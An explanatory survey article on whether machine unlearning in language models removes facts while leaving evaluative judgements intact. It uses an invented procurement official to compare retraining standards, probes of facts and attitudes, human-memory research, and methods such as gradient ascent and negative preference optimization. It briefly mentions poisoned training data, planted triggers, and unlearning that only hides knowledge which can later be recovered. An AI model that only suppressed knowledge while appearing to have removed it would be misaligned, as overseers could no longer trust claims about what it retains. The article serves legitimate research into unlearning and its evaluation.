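# Whether machine unlearning removes facts from models while leaving evaluative associations intact

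## What machine unlearning is and how success is defined

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training material, or what was learned from it, no longer affects the model. The term comes from Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They wanted computer systems to forget a piece of data along with its "lineage", meaning everything computed from it, so that later operations would run "as if the data had never existed". In one of their examples, a colleague in their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on Google. After the colleague deleted the search from his history, the inference that he liked the show remained, and news about it kept appearing on his phone.

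The same problem is harder in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model may learn both a fact about a person and a negative association with that person from the same articles. Whether unlearning removes both depends partly on the method and partly on how success is defined, which researchers disagree about.

### Why there is no record to delete

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. No step stores the text itself. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes what remains as a "compressed representation of the training data".

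Interpretability researchers have a rough picture of how models store facts in their weights. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), most factual recall happens in the MLP layers, blocks of weights that transform the model's internal representation of each word. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model combines the two parts of his name into a single internal feature that represents him. Other weights connect this feature to features such as "plays basketball" and add them to the representation whenever the name appears. On this account, a fact is a connection between features. Nothing obviously limits this mechanism to facts, so it could also link a name to an evaluation such as "dishonest".

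These connections overlap. Models represent far more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) points to evidence of it in production models as well as toy ones. Storing one fact per neuron, as in the older picture, would also waste capacity, according to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026). An engineer therefore cannot look up the weights that hold one document and set them to zero. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody has a clean way to identify and delete a contained piece of information from a model's parameters. Deleting the document from the training archive is easy but leaves the existing model unchanged, so it protects only future models, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) observe in *Descent-to-Delete*.

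### Who asks for deletion

Privacy was the first motivation for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still debatable. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a request to stop using data, an email in which the UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Neel and colleagues describe the European right as one to have "negative information" taken down in certain circumstances. A person who invokes it may care less about the fact itself than about what others conclude from it.

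Copyright is the second motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), notes that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over alleged unauthorised use of their content. It also reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a decision a court later overturned. The third motive is safety. A report for the AI Seoul Summit, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, recommended unlearning to help remove capabilities that could assist people in making explosives or biological or chemical weapons, or in carrying out cyberattacks.

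Xu and colleagues point out that a request for a language model to unlearn something need not identify any part of the training data, because the unwanted fact or ability may come from unknown documents. A Biobank participant can point to specific records, but nobody can list every text from which a model learned chemistry. Most of the disagreement over how to define unlearning comes from this difference.

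### The retraining standard

Suppose a model was trained on newspaper articles reporting that a certain surgeon falsified a drug trial, and we want to remove their influence. These articles are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The obvious way to remove the articles' influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The classical definitions of unlearning measure success by how close the unlearned model is to this new model, called the retrained reference.

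They do not demand identical weights, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so the same data yield a slightly different model each time. Ginart and colleagues therefore compared distributions, the whole spread of models that a procedure could produce. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Exact unlearning requires that

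Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

The probability of ending up with any particular model must be the same whether one unlearns the forget set or retrains from scratch without it. Agreement between the two resulting models on a list of test questions is a much weaker standard.

Approximate unlearning allows some slack, which two small numbers measure, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Neel and colleagues took the form from differential privacy, a branch of statistics that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Call the outcome of unlearning U and the outcome of retraining T. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

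Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T ∈ S] + δ

Pr[T ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Any kind of model must be about as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes the exact one. Guo and colleagues (2019) use a closely related definition in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* and point out that retraining from scratch meets it trivially.

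Because the definition applies to every set S of models, it covers opinions and decisions without mentioning them, since any behaviour that follows from the weights defines such a set. Suppose S contains all the models that advise a hospital against hiring the surgeon, with ε set at 0.1 and δ at 0.001. If 2% of retrained models would give that advice, then at most about 2.3% of unlearned models may give it. The second inequality prevents unlearning from reducing a behaviour too far. If 30% of retrained models would advise against the surgeon because of material in the retain set, the figure after unlearning may not fall below about 27%.

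This standard remains an ideal for large language models. Neel and colleagues proved their guarantees for convex models, which are mathematically simple and do not include neural networks. Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all such methods come from older kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly. Retraining is possible in principle but takes a great deal of computation. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates why retraining for each request is impractical by citing Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023), which took about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train.

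*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which an outsider would have to audit. The paper shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to practically the same weights, because training moves the weights by the average effect of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. A company could therefore claim that its unchanged model might have arisen without the disputed data, and declare the unlearning complete. The argument is strongest when someone offers a single finished model as proof. The ε–δ definition compares two procedures, so inspecting one set of weights could not confirm it anyway.

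*Forget Unlearning* (2022) raises a separate worry about systems that handle a series of deletions. The internal data such a system keeps between requests can still hold traces of a deleted record and affect later releases, even when each released model looks right. Neel and colleagues had already distinguished guarantees for the published model from stricter ones for the system's entire saved state.

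Retraining also guarantees less than a layperson might expect. A retrained model can still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case involving CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These included personal photographs, some from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw something very close to Mickey Mouse. Under the retraining standard, this is not a failure, because the information came from data the model was allowed to keep.

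### Removal, suppression and the dispute over the word

Because retraining is so expensive, most work on language models has a more modest aim. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals, removal and suppression. Removal, in the strict sense, leaves no more information about the forget set in the weights than the retrained reference has. Suppression leaves the information in the weights but makes it less likely to appear in answers. If a model has learned to reply "I don't know" about the surgeon's trial, or sits behind a filter that blocks his name, the information may only be suppressed. *SoK* (2025), another survey of the field, sorts methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression, then examines whether the methods intended for removal achieve it.

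Both goals are called unlearning. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task broadly as eliminating the influence of "unlearning targets" and the associated abilities while preserving performance on everything else. A target may be a set of documents or a topic. In the paper's example, an experiment on the Harry Potter books, the aim was to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or the news. The paper acknowledges that researchers often leave the boundary of a target vague. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the classical definition. It argues that full retraining is generally infeasible, so the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference. It restates the goal as requiring that the model no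 longer memorise content from the forget set and that it preserve all other content.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for its classical sense, in which a model is made at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They propose other names for everything else, including suppression, obfuscation, editing and refusal. Their main argument is that blocking a topic is a policy choice with no objectively correct scope. The training data cannot determine, for example, whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital, or whether forgetting Stephen King includes forgetting film adaptations of his novels. They also worry about scoring, because a model that refuses every question on a topic gets a perfect mark for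 forgetting, although a retrained model would often have given a partly correct answer.

Some people hold that withholding information is enough, because the harm lies in exposure. Yoon and colleagues accept this where control of outputs is the whole aim, but not where someone has asked for the influence of the data to end. They answer the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model by saying that researchers should name the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added. That is reasonable for laboratory studies, in which researchers usually add the forget set late and can save such a copy, but it helps much less with material scattered through the original training data. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers tied each qualified version to an explicit guarantee and a baseline.

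*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), published within months of Yoon and colleagues' paper, defines unlearning differently. It uses "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning, where the model should match one retrained without the examples in the forget set. It reserves "unlearning" for a more ambitious goal, in which the forget set is only a sample of some concept or behaviour and the model should match one that never saw any instance of it. If D is the training data, F the forget set and F_full every training example of the concept, untraining aims at Train(D without F) and unlearning at Train(D without F_full).

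Untraining and unlearning can produce different results. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to delete two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the deleted star, because stars were rare. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape. They explain the contrast by two kinds of influence. An example's self-influence is how much training on it raises the model's chance of getting that example right. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has high self-influence, because no model would give that answer without having seen the photograph. Cross-influence is how much training on an example raises the model's chance of getting a different example right. When both are low, correct untraining changes nothing. They also cite experiments on corrupted training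 data in which methods that worked well with a complete list of the bad examples failed catastrophically with a partial one.

By their account, a privacy request calls for untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge or planted triggers calls for unlearning. Some cases are harder to classify. They treat the removal of copyrighted Harry Potter sentences as untraining, but the experiment they cite is one that Liu and colleagues describe as targeting the topic wherever the model had encountered it. They also concede that in practice nobody may be able to list F_full, and that some general abilities draw on so many kinds of data that no natural F_full exists. Still, their version of unlearning offers a definite, if hypothetical, model to compare with, which topic-blocking does not.

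### What the standards require of a judgement

In the surgeon example, suppose a model trained on the articles can report the falsified trial and also advises hospitals against hiring him. Under the retraining standard, if its negative assessment of him came only from the forget set, the unlearned model must not keep it, because a retrained model would not have it. If other texts in the retain set also criticise him, some of that assessment may remain. Yoon and colleagues state the general rule that unlearning must remove any ability derived from the data that the retrained model would lack. The hiring advice resembles what Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence, since the articles change the model's answer to a question they don't address.

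Under their own, wider definition of unlearning, the answer depends on what counts as the concept. If the concept is the falsified trial, articles that call the surgeon arrogant without mentioning the trial stay in the training data, and much of the model's low opinion of him may remain. If the concept is the surgeon himself, those articles are removed too, along with all of the low opinion.

Nobody has said what should happen under the topic-blocking standard when a request names only facts but a judgement based on them remains. The literature does treat biases as possible targets (Qiu and colleagues list them beside people and books as things a model might have to forget), but in those cases the request names the judgement itself. Qiu and colleagues' goal of removing memorised content does not clearly cover a leftover judgement, because the articles may never have stated the opinion that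 the model drew from them. Liu and colleagues' definition could even protect the judgement, because it requires a model's answers to questions outside the target to stay consistent. A question about whom to hire that mentions no trial could easily count as outside the target, and a method would then earn credit for leaving the distrust unchanged.

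## Telling a fact from an evaluative association

To find out whether a judgement remains after a model unlearns the fact behind it, researchers have to measure the two separately. In an invented example, Oren Talvik is head of procurement in the city of Marsk. Twenty articles in a model's training data report that he took 40,000 euros from a construction company, Norbru, in return for a bridge contract. The model can recount the bribe. It also describes Talvik in hostile terms and advises employers against hiring him. An engineer then applies an unlearning method, using the twenty articles as the forget set. The retain set is the rest of the training data, including Talvik's biography and the city's council minutes.

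### Definitions

A fact is a statement that one can check as true or false. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach, born in, Rantzau", and treats the forget set as a list of these triples. One triple in the invented case is "Talvik, took a bribe from, Norbru". On this definition, a model has unlearned a fact when it is about as uncertain of the object as a model trained without that fact. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

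H(Y) = −Σ P(Y) log P(Y)

The sum runs over every possible object Y. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. But a model that gives Norbru 90% and a rival firm 10% has the same entropy as one with the percentages reversed, so a comparison with the retrained reference should also include which answers get the probability.

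An evaluative association is a learned link between a subject and a judgement of it, such as approval, distrust or blame. No public record could settle whether Talvik deserves distrust, so there is no correct answer to test for. The association shows only in how the model describes him, rates him or decides about him, and it is a matter of degree. Suppose the original model rates his trustworthiness at 22 out of 100 and the retrained reference rates it at 55. The articles then account for 33 points. If the unlearned model gives him 30, most of their effect remains:

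share left = (reference − unlearned) / (reference − original) = (55 − 30) / (55 − 22) ≈ 76%

### Judgements that no article states

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues call anything literally present in the training data observed information. Latent information is not literally there but can be derived by a model, and it ranges from simple deductions to the complex patterns that people usually call capabilities. If an editorial calls Talvik a disgrace, that verdict is observed information, while a low trust rating that the model derives from twenty news reports that state no verdict is latent.

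Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for effects of the forget set that generalise beyond its examples. They imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Their other examples include persistent habits of style and behaviour caused by poisoned data, meaning training examples designed to do harm.

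Distrust of a person is not really a capability, and Yoon and colleagues do not list it, but it can generalise in the same way. The articles about Talvik might also make the model's outputs about his deputy, or about procurement officials in general, less favourable. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for such effects with new tasks that reuse no prompts from the forget set, and comparing the results with those from the retrained reference. For example, a tester might ask the model to write a letter of recommendation for Talvik.

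### How to measure each

A direct probe asks for the fact itself: "Which company bribed Oren Talvik?" Scoring the written answer as right or wrong is the simplest method, but the probabilities behind it reveal more. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then compared the false capital with the true one:

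preference for the false answer = exp(L_false) / [exp(L_true) + exp(L_false)]

L is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A value above one half means that the false answer has a higher L than the true one. The size of the gap also matters, because a test that recorded only the top answer would miss some changes. For some countries, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first after the false training, but its lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log probability).

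Judgements need a different kind of test, and the simplest is to ask the model for a rating. Ratings depend heavily on wording, so a careful test repeats the question many times. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate Straattaal, a Dutch street language, and Standard Dutch from 0 to 100 on six attributes. The researchers used eight versions of the instructions, for a total of 96 prompts. They ran each prompt five times and varied the group perspective the model had to take, which produced 1,440 responses per model. They then subtracted one variety's rating from the other's in each matched pair. For Talvik, the natural partner is an official with a similar career and no scandal, here called Jonas Erdal. Comparing their ratings would show whether unlearning had simply made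 the model rate everybody at 50.

The tone of free text is a less obtrusive measure, provided that the scorer separates tone towards the person from the tone of the whole answer. A reply could condemn bribery at length and still describe Talvik warmly. *VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score both kinds of tone in texts that six models wrote about 2,613 subjects, including people, countries and religions, and found that the two often differed. The main scorer's ratings of whether a text was positive or negative about its subject correlated at 0.94 with human ratings. The study also found that the framing of the prompt explained about 14% of the variation in tone, and the choice of model only about 1%. A tester who changes the prompts between the measurements before and after unlearning could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for an effect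 of unlearning.

*VISTA* (2026) used a simpler scale, with GPT-5.2 rating the sentiment towards a named entity from 1 to 5. When the choice was between negative and positive, GPT-5.2's ratings matched those of human annotators on 91.5% of sampled responses. Most disagreements concerned borderline texts with a score of 3. This is a weakness for tests of unlearning, because a model that has never read about the bribe may well write about Talvik in the same neutral way.

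Ratings and descriptions can also miss an association that the model does not express openly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 showed almost no social bias on standard benchmarks. But when they asked it to write "black" or "white" beside each word in a list, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) likewise reports that the models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender".

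Bai and colleagues adapted their task from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. The version for language models counts the pairings instead. It also works with individual names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) had models sort words such as "joy", "peace", "agony" and "failure" between the names GPT, Gemini and Claude, two names at a time. Suppose a model sorts eight good and eight bad words between Talvik and Erdal, and gives Talvik seven bad words and two good ones. Erdal gets the remaining six good words and one bad one. Bai and colleagues' formula adds the bad share of Talvik's words to the good share of Erdal's and subtracts one:

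score = 7/9 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.63

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no difference between the two names. Because the model must assign every word to one of the names, a single run can produce a high score by chance. Bai and colleagues therefore shuffled the words, varied the instructions and averaged over many runs. The word lists should also leave out words such as "bribe", which would again test whether the model knows the fact.

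Decision probes come closest to measuring the harm a leftover judgement could do. Bai and colleagues had a model invent profiles of two candidates, then asked it which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. They preferred such comparisons to separate ratings because psychologists have found them better at revealing implicit bias in people. A score of 0.5 means that neither group does worse. Their word-pairing scores predicted these decisions better than an older measure based on the models' internal word representations, which suggests that the pairings reflect more than behaviour on the word task itself. The models refused about a fifth of the decision tasks. A tester should report refusals separately, since a refusal to compare Talvik with Erdal gives little evidence of how the model judges either man.

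Decisions can depend on facts as well as judgements. In Tian and Rizoiu's game *Guess the Capital*, a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to pick one of eight city cards, so the pick can change only if the model's answers change. Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. Hiring advice about Talvik follows no fixed rule and could rest on the bribe or on a general negative association with him, so a tester has to combine it with direct probes.

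### Possible outcomes for Talvik

The retrained reference would have learned about Talvik from his biography and the council minutes. If asked who bribed him, it might answer that it has no information about a bribe, or guess a company. It would rate him about as favorably as the remaining texts warrant. The table compares this reference with four possible results of unlearning.

| Result | Direct questions about the bribe | Ratings, word pairings and decisions about Talvik | Thorough search for the bribe, including further training | Questions about other officials |
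|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | No knowledge | As the retain set warrants | Nothing found | Normal |
| Fact and distrust both gone | As reference | As reference | As reference | Normal |
| Fact gone, distrust kept | As reference | More negative than reference | As reference | Normal |
| Fact hidden, both kept | No correct answer | More negative than reference | Bribe found | Normal |
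| General damage | No correct answer | Erratic, or the same for everyone | Little found | Worse than before |

A model that has lost the fact but kept the distrust can give the same results on direct questions and ratings as a model that still contains the fact but does not reveal it. Only the thorough search can distinguish the two cases, so a claim that a judgement has outlasted its fact is only as reliable as that search.

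### Hard cases

"Talvik was convicted of fraud" is a factual claim because court records can confirm or refute it, even though it sounds like a condemnation. An evaluative association is a judgement the model adds to that fact, such as refusing to trust him with an unrelated task. A tester who counted every mention of a conviction as hostile tone would be measuring the fact twice, once as a fact and once as an evaluation.

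"Talvik is corrupt" is harder to sort. Philosophers call words like "corrupt", "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they both describe and judge, while thin words such as "good" and "bad" only judge. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) surveys the open question of how the description and the judgement fit together. If an unlearned model still applies "corrupt" to Talvik, it may have kept the information that he sells favours, a general negative association, or both. Testing words with different descriptive content can help distinguish these cases. If the model applies "corrupt" to him but never "lazy" or "cruel", it has probably kept something of the fact. If it applies all three words to him more often than the reference does, a broader negative association is more likely.

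In other cases a model keeps a story without its details. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers wrote training passages that varied the number and the wording independently, and found that models could learn the arson story without the inflated figure. The story assigns blame, but "police arrested people for arson" is still a checkable statement, so it counts as residual knowledge. The same applies if the model forgets the 40,000 euros and the name Norbru but still writes that somebody bought the bridge contract.

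Finally, the retain set may support the same judgement, so the right score can't be determined from the forget set alone. Suppose former employees complain in other articles that Talvik bullied them, and the retrained reference therefore rates him at 40 instead of 55. A successful unlearned model should also give him 40, because a score of 55 would mean it had lost something it should have kept.

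### Three hypotheses about the judgement

Whether a model still distrusts Talvik after unlearning the bribe depends on how it produces that distrust. It may store no opinion of him and infer one each time a question calls for it. Asked about hiring him, it would recall the bribe, connect bribery with dishonesty and advise against him. If so, removing knowledge of the bribe from the weights also removes the distrust, even though nobody targeted it. Suppressing that knowledge might not, because a model that has learned not to mention the bribe could still use it to answer a question about hiring. Distrust inferred this way should remain wherever the fact remains, and weaken as the fact becomes harder to recover.

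Alternatively, training may have linked Talvik's name directly to untrustworthiness, separately from its link to the bribe. The distrust would then remain even if the fact were completely removed, and an engineer could also remove the distrust and keep the fact. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently. This makes a separate link somewhat more plausible, but toxicity is a manner of writing, and a model's output can express distrust of Talvik in polite language.

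The two might also share part of their representation, as the overlap of features in language models suggests. Unlearning the bribe would then weaken the distrust somewhat, and might also change how the model evaluates other people it associates with wrongdoing. The results would vary with the method and the examples in the retain set. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examined this kind of overlap in networks that represent two features, A and B, in the same space. The output stage could suppress B while leaving A's output intact, even though B remained recoverable inside the network. Training on the other outputs could also weaken B without any training signal aimed at B. A method might therefore suppress the bribe in the model's output and leave the distrust, or weaken the distrust by accident.

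Further training can help tell these hypotheses apart. If the unlearned model computes its judgements, training it on a single neutral sentence about the bribe should restore the distrust along with the fact. But the same sentence would probably also make the retrained reference judge Talvik more harshly, so the reference needs the same training, and only a difference between the two models counts as evidence. The reverse experiment, removing the distrust, is cleaner. If the model still recounts the bribe accurately afterwards and judges other bribe-takers as harshly as before, the distrust cannot have been just a conclusion drawn from the bribe each time. A model may also do both, storing judgements of people who appear often in its training data and computing them for the rest.

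### Parallels in human memory

Tian and Rizoiu compare their bushfire results with two findings from psychology. One is the continued influence effect, in which people go on reasoning from information after learning that it was false. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports the best-known experiment, in which students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Some read that paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet where a short circuit may have started the fire, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group referred to the paint and gas more often when explaining the fire. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) put this difference at about 1.5 standard deviations,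 a large effect, and found it again with 44 French speakers. They doubt an earlier replication that found no difference between the groups, although its control group had also read about the paint and gas, in the correction itself.

Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate correction left as many false inferences as a late one, which counts against the obvious explanation that readers draw conclusions before the correction arrives and fail to revise them all. This resembles the hypothesis that a judgement is computed on demand from a fact that is still in memory. The false information also has to explain something to have this effect. In an earlier paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert told some readers that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. Those readers drew an average of 1.1 inferences about such materials, compared with 3.4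 among readers who had believed they were in the closet until a correction. In a second experiment, a bare correction left 4.1 such inferences, almost as many as no correction (4.3). A correction that also offered another cause, petrol-soaked rags, reduced the number to 2.6.

The most important difference between correction and unlearning is that a correction adds information to memory and leaves the false information in place, while unlearning is supposed to remove it. Almost all (95%) of the readers who received the bare correction could recall it. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) also notes that misinformation can continue to influence people even when they remember the retraction well. A closer counterpart to correction is a model that learns a falsehood and then trains on the truth, or one that only suppresses the fact.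 The warehouse studies also measured beliefs about the cause of a fire, not attitudes towards a person, though Johnson and Seifert cite older work in which information that people had been told to disregard still swayed their judgements.

The other finding comes from fuzzy-trace theory (Reyna and Brainerd, 1995), which holds that people store a verbatim trace of exact words and numbers and a separate gist trace of the meaning, and that the gist lasts longer. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, cites experiments against many psychologists' earlier assumption that people extract the gist from the verbatim trace and then discard the details. In tests soon after reading, for example, how well people recognised the exact sentences did not predict whether they also "recognised" new sentences with the same meaning. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports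 three experiments with five- and eight-year-olds whose results fit the theory's prediction that false memories based on gist can outlast true ones based on exact detail.

Fuzzy-trace theory's two parallel memory traces look much like the hypothesis of separate storage, but gist is not the same as judgement. The gist of the Talvik articles, that he sold a contract, is a fact. The theory therefore bears more directly on remembering a story without its figures than on distrusting someone after forgetting the story. It also describes forgetting over time, whereas a model's weights change only when somebody trains or edits them and chooses what to target. Reyna argues that learned associations alone cannot explain how human gist memory behaves. Language models learn from statistical associations between words, so the human evidence gives little reason to expect the same two traces in them. The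 two psychological findings do not form a single theory either. Schooler (1998), in *The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories*, considers fuzzy-trace theory illuminating about why people falsely recognise related words, but less useful for explaining the effects of misinformation.

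## How unlearning methods change a model

An engineer who wants a model to forget the twenty articles about Oren Talvik will rarely retrain it from scratch. She trains the existing model a little further to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The loss usually has two parts:

loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from what it learned from the articles. The retain loss falls as the model keeps its behaviour on other material, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, still used three of the best-known methods as baselines: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and representation misdirection.

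A forget loss targets either the words a model produces after particular prompts or its activations (the numbers its layers compute) for particular texts. So if the articles state no verdict on Talvik, unlearning them can affect the model's distrust of him only indirectly. None of the experiments below measured how a model judged a person after unlearning facts about them, so the predictions about Talvik here are inferences from how the losses work.

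### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y | x). Here x is a question or a stretch of text, y is the continuation in the training data, θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, write each step as

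θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇ℓ

where ℓ is the prediction loss on an example from the forget set, ∇ℓ (the gradient) is the direction in which changing the weights raises ℓ fastest, and η is the size of the step. Training takes the same step with a minus sign, so the hope is that ascent will undo it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the method as a loss to minimise, with E_F for the average over the forget set:

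L_GA(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y | x)]

To see what one step does, suppose the model has read "The company that bribed Oren Talvik was" and has only four candidates for the next token. Each candidate v has a score z_v, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w)

The sum runs over all candidates w. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score of the target, "Norbru", by η(1 − p) and raises the score of every other token by η times that token's probability. The table uses η = 2, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes in score easy to see.

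| Next token | Before | Change in score, first step | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbru | 70.0% | −0.60 | 48.2% | 15.0% |
| a | 20.0% | +0.40 | 37.4% | 69.5% |
| Hestvik (a rival firm) | 8.0% | +0.16 | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| unknown | 2.0% | +0.04 | 2.6% | 2.4% |

In the first step, the probability of "Norbru" falls by 21.8 percentage points, and "a" gains 17.4 of them, or 80%. If the other three tokens had shared the loss in proportion to their probabilities, "a" would have gained only two thirds of it. A likelier token gains more because its score rises more and that rise multiplies a larger starting probability. After the second step, the model gives "a" about the same probability it originally gave "Norbru", and the probability of "unknown" has begun to fall. The entropy has hardly changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.89 nats. The word "a" could easily lead into "a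 construction company that wanted the bridge contract", which reveals most of the fact.

In a real model the step changes weights that many prompts share, so other answers change as well. The loss also has no lower limit. As the probability of "Norbru" approaches zero, its logarithm keeps falling, and the amount each step takes off its score grows towards η when it should shrink. The model soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. A good stopping point is hard to choose, as Yao and colleagues saw when they unlearned harmful answers from a small model, OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches the model still gave harmful replies, even though the loss on those answers had passed 60, which would suggest thorough forgetting. After about 1,000 batches it answered the same prompts with blank space, and in some runs of that length it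 also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

Gradient ascent pushes down only the words that occur in the articles, so it never pushes down a judgement they don't contain, such as "untrustworthy". It could even make the model's language about Talvik more hostile. Suppose an article has "Talvik, the city's head of procurement", and after "the" the original model gives some probability to "disgraced". The step lowers "city" and raises "disgraced", just as it raised "a" in the table. Neutral reporting contains many such positions. But if the model infers its distrust from the bribe, weaker recall of the bribe should soften it, and a collapse would destroy the distrust along with everything else. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

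### Negative preference optimization and the squeezing effect

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent the collapse. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treated each forget-set answer as a rejected one and dropped the preferred one:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

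The new symbols are π_ref, the probability under the original model, and β, a positive number that controls how soon the method slows down. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two models are identical and W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.35 when the probability of "Norbru" drops from 70% to 15%, and to 0.03 when it reaches 1%. Examples that the model has already unlearned therefore have little effect on further updates. As β approaches zero, this damping disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the drift in the classifier's weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

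"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a dataset of invented biographies of 200 authors. When the researchers unlearned 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss produced a model statistically close to one retrained without those authors while preserving most of its general ability. The unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong details. The researchers were surprised that a stronger retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specifics.

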